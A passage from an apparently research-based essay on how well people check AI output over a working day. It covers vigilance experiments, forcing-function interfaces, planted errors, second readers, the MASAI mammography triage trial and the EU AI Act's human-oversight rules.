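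The same model suggests how long to spend on each output. Another minute of reading is worthwhile as long as it prevents more than a minute of later trouble. If q is the share of outputs with an error, c the minutes lost when an error gets through and R the minutes needed to repair one that she finds, the best checking time is

V = κ × ln[q(c − R)/κ]

as long as the result is positive. With q at 2%, c at 600 minutes and R at 10, she should spend about 4.3 minutes on each output, which allows about 97 a day. To give 600 outputs the same attention, she would need 43 hours.

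The formula assumes that she knows the error rate. If she believes that the model is ten times more reliable than it is, she will take q to be 0.2% and conclude that, at these costs, she shouldn't check at all. She would also appear very productive. Lijo compares two analysts who receive the same AI draft. Anyone who measured only speed would prefer the analyst who approves the draft in six minutes to the one who spends 34 minutes finding and correcting two wrong figures.

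### What a day-long experiment would need to measure

To find out whether people can check AI output all day, researchers would need to plant known errors in it, count false alarms as well as hits, and stagger the checkers' starting times and breaks. Some of the planted errors should be very obvious, to help detect lapses in attention. Independent reviewers could also search a sample of the output for the AI's own mistakes, without knowing who had checked it or when.

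Researchers should assign outputs to each hour at random and either keep the hourly quota constant or vary it at random. Otherwise, they could mistake the effects of harder outputs or an end-of-day rush for the effects of tiredness.

Trust needs to be tested in a similar way. Researchers would have to keep the AI's error rate constant through the day, and could tell different groups different things about it. Lijo tried telling AI reviewers, rather than people, different things about the error rate. When he told a reviewer that drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they really did, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. It is not known whether people would react as strongly.

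Researchers could also log how long each output stayed open and whether the checker consulted the source. If she caught fewer errors in the afternoon and had stopped opening sources, she might be withholding effort. If she opened them as often as before but still missed more errors, she more likely lost concentration. Researchers should also record sleep and follow people for several weeks, since the novelty of the first day could hide a decline that appears once the work is routine.

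The main obstacle is that such an experiment would have to be very large because errors are rare. Researchers would need about 177 errors in the morning and 177 in the afternoon to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 80% to 67%, assuming each error is independent. If 2% of outputs are faulty and each person checks 60 a day, that takes about 295 days of work, or 30 people for two weeks. Detecting a fall of three percentage points would take nearly 4,900 days of work.

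Planting more errors would reduce these numbers. But people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are common, so an experiment with errors in a quarter of the outputs could show no decline even if one occurs at 2%. Researchers could test part of the group at each rate to see whether the results match.

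## Ways of keeping people critical of AI output

Until someone runs a day-long experiment, employers have to choose among measures that researchers have only partly tested. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists many of them, from interfaces that slow people down to enforced breaks, but reports no new experiment. Which measure works best depends on why people miss errors.

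### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

An interface can hide the AI's answer until the checker has given her own. This mainly addresses misplaced trust, but it also prevents some lapses of attention, because she has to read the question to answer it.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", which are meant to make people think before they accept advice. In an online study that took about 15 minutes, 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some versions, people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the three versions with forcing functions, people either answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked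 a button.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs helped when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. On the rest, the averages imply that people were right about 72% of the time with immediate suggestions and 67% with forcing. This gap may be due to chance. If it is real, forcing would lower overall accuracy when the AI is rarely wrong, for example from about 71% to 66% at an error rate of 2%.

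The three forcing designs didn't differ detectably, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. People found the forcing designs more complex. They also tended to do worse when the AI's suggestions were wrong if they were using a design they liked and trusted more, so an employer who let staff choose their interface might end up with the least effective one.

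In a randomised trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), *From Tool to Teammate*, doctors who assessed cases before seeing the AI's analysis did no better than doctors who saw the analysis first. The 70 doctors worked through up to six difficult cases in one-hour sessions. The AI-first group scored 85% and the other group 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher. Among doctors who followed the instructions, giving their own assessment first took about a minute and a half (15%) longer per case.

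The AI in this trial scored at least as well as the doctors who used it, so early access to its advice was likely to help. The trial measured the quality of the final answers, not how often doctors caught a wrong suggestion. When doctors used the AI as a second opinion, they pasted in their own answers. The AI was supposed to analyse the case independently first, but transcripts suggested that the doctors' answers influenced its analysis. An interface that asks users for their own judgement first should therefore also hide that judgement from the AI while it analyses the case.

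Having an answer of one's own doesn't stop the AI's answer from pulling on it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. One way to measure the AI's influence is

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

An expert who moves from 40% to 50% after the AI suggests 60% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.51, so experts moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, whether this made their own better or worse. They seemed to rely on the AI more under time pressure.

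*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people who worked independently before using a language model did better when they had enough time, but worse when they were short of it. An employer who adds this step without lowering the quota could therefore make checking worse.

Forcing designs also don't work for every kind of decision. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about the risk of psychiatric patients becoming violent. The designs were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record their estimate, evidence and confidence before they see the AI's output, but leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or make them stick to a wrong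 first estimate.

Someone checking AI answers to customers could look up the most important fact before reading each answer. She can't write a full reply first, because she would then be doing the whole job herself. For a refund question, she would open the policy and enter "30 days" before the AI's answer appeared. If the answer allowed 60 days, the conflict would be easy to notice. This would not help her catch errors elsewhere in the answer, such as an invented rule about postage.

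### Questions about the AI's work

An interface can also show the AI's work and then ask the checker to question it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested this on 214 people in sessions of about an hour (*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 2026). Participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, and three of the plans contained a deliberate error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

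Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most. But people who answered it differed significantly only from those who answered the what-if question, not from the control group. In the raw figures, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback, but after adjustment for differences between people and tasks, their odds of being accurate were less than half those of the control group. The study is therefore not good evidence that such questions help. Participants rated the what-if question as more helpful, although the people who answered it accepted the most faulty work.

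Making AI output easier to check may be more promising than asking people to reflect. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the task alone. When an AI answers a question about refunds, a link to the exact sentence in the policy would probably help the checker more than a paragraph defending the answer.

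### Planted errors with feedback

Planting errors in AI output makes faulty items more common, which should discourage a checker from becoming too reluctant to flag them. If she learns immediately that she has missed a planted error, she also has a reason to trust the AI less. Airports already do something similar by inserting fictional weapons into X-ray images.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and giving checkers who miss them a break, a different task or more training, but they don't test this. Dong and colleagues planted errors in an AI's ratings but didn't test giving checkers feedback.

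A single missed error is weak evidence that a checker needs a break. Suppose she catches 80% of ordinary errors when attentive and 67% once she begins to lapse on 16% of the answers, as in the earlier example. Lapsing raises her chance of missing a given error from 20% to 33%, which is only 1.65 times as high. With ten planted errors a day, even an attentive checker would miss at least one on 89% of days.

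Very obvious errors are better than subtle ones for detecting lapses in attention. If an error is obvious enough to give a d′ of 4, a checker would be about 18 times as likely to miss it when lapsing as when attentive. But an employer can't learn much from obvious errors about how well she recognises subtle ones, and so would need to test her with both kinds.

Planting errors also adds work. If 2% of outputs are faulty, raising the share to 10% means giving the checker about 89 planted errors to read for every 1,000 ordinary outputs. Someone must write the errors and make sure none reaches a customer. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. If staff know their scores count, they may learn to recognise planted errors instead of looking for real ones.

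### Rotation, breaks and the design of the job

Rotation means moving people between checking AI output and other work, including the same work without AI. It could reduce lapses by making the day less monotonous. Checkers who also produce answers themselves would keep up the subject knowledge they need to recognise wrong ones. The drawback is that production is slower during the hours without AI.

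In their commentary *Designing for human attention*, Sharpe and Tyndall argue that nobody can sustain perfect attention, and they recommend evidence-based rotation schedules and systems that stay safe when attention lapses. Even if they are right about attention, we can't infer from that how often to rotate people, or whether people lapse more in the eighth hour than in the first. The commentary includes no test of a schedule on people checking AI output. Judging by the laboratory evidence, switching to writing answers for an hour may also refresh checkers less than a break would.

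Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 people with grading experience what would make oversight a better job. The participants first spent 20 minutes checking an AI's grades for 82 student answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading everything but later said this was inefficient. Some felt useless, bored or tired.

All four groups then designed prototypes that sorted or filtered the answers so that people could concentrate on the important ones. Some participants wanted to start with the AI's least certain grades, where they felt most needed. Two groups left out the "accept" and "reject" buttons for individual answers, so that users wouldn't feel obliged to regrade each one. Participants also asked for reminders to take breaks and ways to share odd answers with colleagues.

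These changes might make the work more bearable, but Faas and colleagues studied people's experiences rather than how many errors they caught. Some of the changes could make checking worse. A few participants wanted the AI to behave like a human colleague, but Faas and colleagues note that this may increase bias. Removing the "accept" button also makes it harder to know which answers somebody has read.

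Pay and targets can also affect how critically people check AI output. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice but only 1% of the time with it. When money depended on their answers, people with AI advice declined 7% of the time, overrode the advice more often and answered more accurately. An employer could add an "unsure" button that sends an answer to a colleague, and stop rewarding people for the number of answers they approve. The extra referrals would take time, and a bonus for flagging errors could lead people to flag sound answers.

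### Independent second checkers

A second checker can catch errors that the first missed through inattention or by flagging only clear errors. If each catches 80% of errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 96%. But if each also wrongly flags 5% of sound answers, together they wrongly flag nearly 10%. The labour cost doubles unless the second person checks only a sample or the most serious cases.

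Two people with the same training are unlikely to miss errors independently. Suppose that 10 of every 100 errors look right to both of them, and that each catches 80 of the other 90. If they miss errors independently within those 90, together they would catch about 89 of the 100, compared with 96 if all their misses were independent. The gain is smaller still if the second checker sees the first one's verdict and goes along with it. A shared belief that the model is reliable could also reduce the gain, so a second checker helps more with lapses than with misplaced trust.

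People with different roles may share fewer blind spots. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish people who correct individual outputs from those who look for patterns across many cases and those who enforce legal requirements. In their example, a radiologist corrects one patient's report while a system designer looks for gradual decline in the AI's performance. The designer might notice a recurring error that is too rare for any one radiologist to recognise as a pattern. Mitchell and colleagues add that the person overseeing the AI shouldn't benefit from approving its output.

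### Fewer, better-chosen items: the MASAI trial

An employer can use software to triage items, picking out those that most need attention, instead of trying to keep people alert through hundreds of nearly identical ones. People then have more time for each item, and a larger share of the items they check are real targets. This should counter both hurry and the strict criterion that rare targets encourage.

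The largest randomised test of this approach is the Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence, or MASAI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by AI. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas.

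*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson, Sartor and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the number of readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) added the cancers women developed between screenings.

| | Two readers, no AI | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
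| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Cancers between screenings | 93 | 82 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and screening found 29% more cancers. Fewer cancers appeared between screenings. That difference could be due to chance, but the result is evidence against a large increase in missed cancers.

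The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from triage. The marks may have helped radiologists find cancers they would otherwise have missed, and a high score may have made them search more carefully or recall women more readily. Researchers would need to test the scores and the marks separately to find out. A count of readings also can't show whether the radiologists were less tired, because they may have spent the time saved on other demanding work.

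In MASAI, a radiologist still looked at every woman's images. The trial therefore supports replacing some second readings with software, but it didn't test what happens when nobody looks at the cases the software rates as low risk.

A company checking AI text might be tempted to take that further step and have people read only the answers that software picks out. Suppose a model writes 10,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and the checkers have 7,000 minutes. If they read everything, they have 42 seconds for each answer. If software picks out 1,000 answers that contain 150 of the errors, they have seven minutes for each, and 15% of what they read is wrong instead of 2%. If they catch 80% of the errors in those answers, they find 120 and miss 30. The 50 errors in the answers that the software didn't pick out reach customers unchecked.

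People reading every answer at 42 seconds each would need to catch 60% of the errors to match triage. The earlier estimates for that pace were 67% and 15%, so triage could be slightly worse than reading everything (at 67%) or far better (at 15%). The result depends on how long a proper check takes and how many errors the software misses.

To estimate how many errors remain, the company needs someone to read a random sample of the answers that the software passed. Because those errors are rare, the sample has to be large. In this example, a sample of 300 would have a 19% chance of containing no errors, even though 50 remain among the 9,000. The software also shouldn't select answers for human review based only on the model's confidence, because fluent, confident errors would then go straight to customers.

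### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely too much on the output.

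People can know about a bias and still be affected by it. Everett's team reminded their doctors that the AI could make mistakes, and Dong's experts received a similar warning, yet they still missed more than half of the planted errors. A provider could warn its users clearly without knowing whether they check any better as a result. Gaube and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which oversight counts as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

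Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no limit on hours, volume or time without a break, unlike the European rule for airport screeners or the American one for cervical smears. It also doesn't require employers to measure how many errors their overseers miss. Article 26 requires employers using high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. That support might include enough time for each case, but the Act doesn't specify how much. Article 14 requires a second checker only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a database. Two people must verify each match separately, with some exceptions for policing, border control and asylum.

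An amending law has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and exam grading, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Many ordinary uses of AI, including most answers to customers about refunds, are unlikely to count as high-risk, so Article 14 probably won't cover the people who check them.

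### Evidence from hours of work and from short sessions

Triage and second readers have the best evidence from ordinary work. MASAI recruited women for about 20 months, and screening programmes have used two readers for much longer. But MASAI's main results compare the two groups overall and don't compare a radiologist's first hour of reading with her fifth. Years of airport data on fictional weapons show that planted targets can measure detection over long periods, but not that feedback on planted errors would keep someone critical of AI text all day.

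The evidence for having people answer before they see the AI's answer comes from single sessions of about 15 minutes to an hour, as does the evidence on questions about the AI's plan. Rotating people between checking and producing work has even less support, because those who recommend it for AI oversight haven't tested it in that setting. Mackworth tested rest over two-hour watches, but the people in his study had no AI to rely on.

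Short sessions are a particular problem for testing interfaces that make people enter their own answer before seeing the AI's, because people may find ways round that step over time. A checker who has to enter her own answer 60 times a day might be careful on Monday but by Thursday type a quick guess to make the AI's answer appear. Researchers would have to follow her for weeks to notice.
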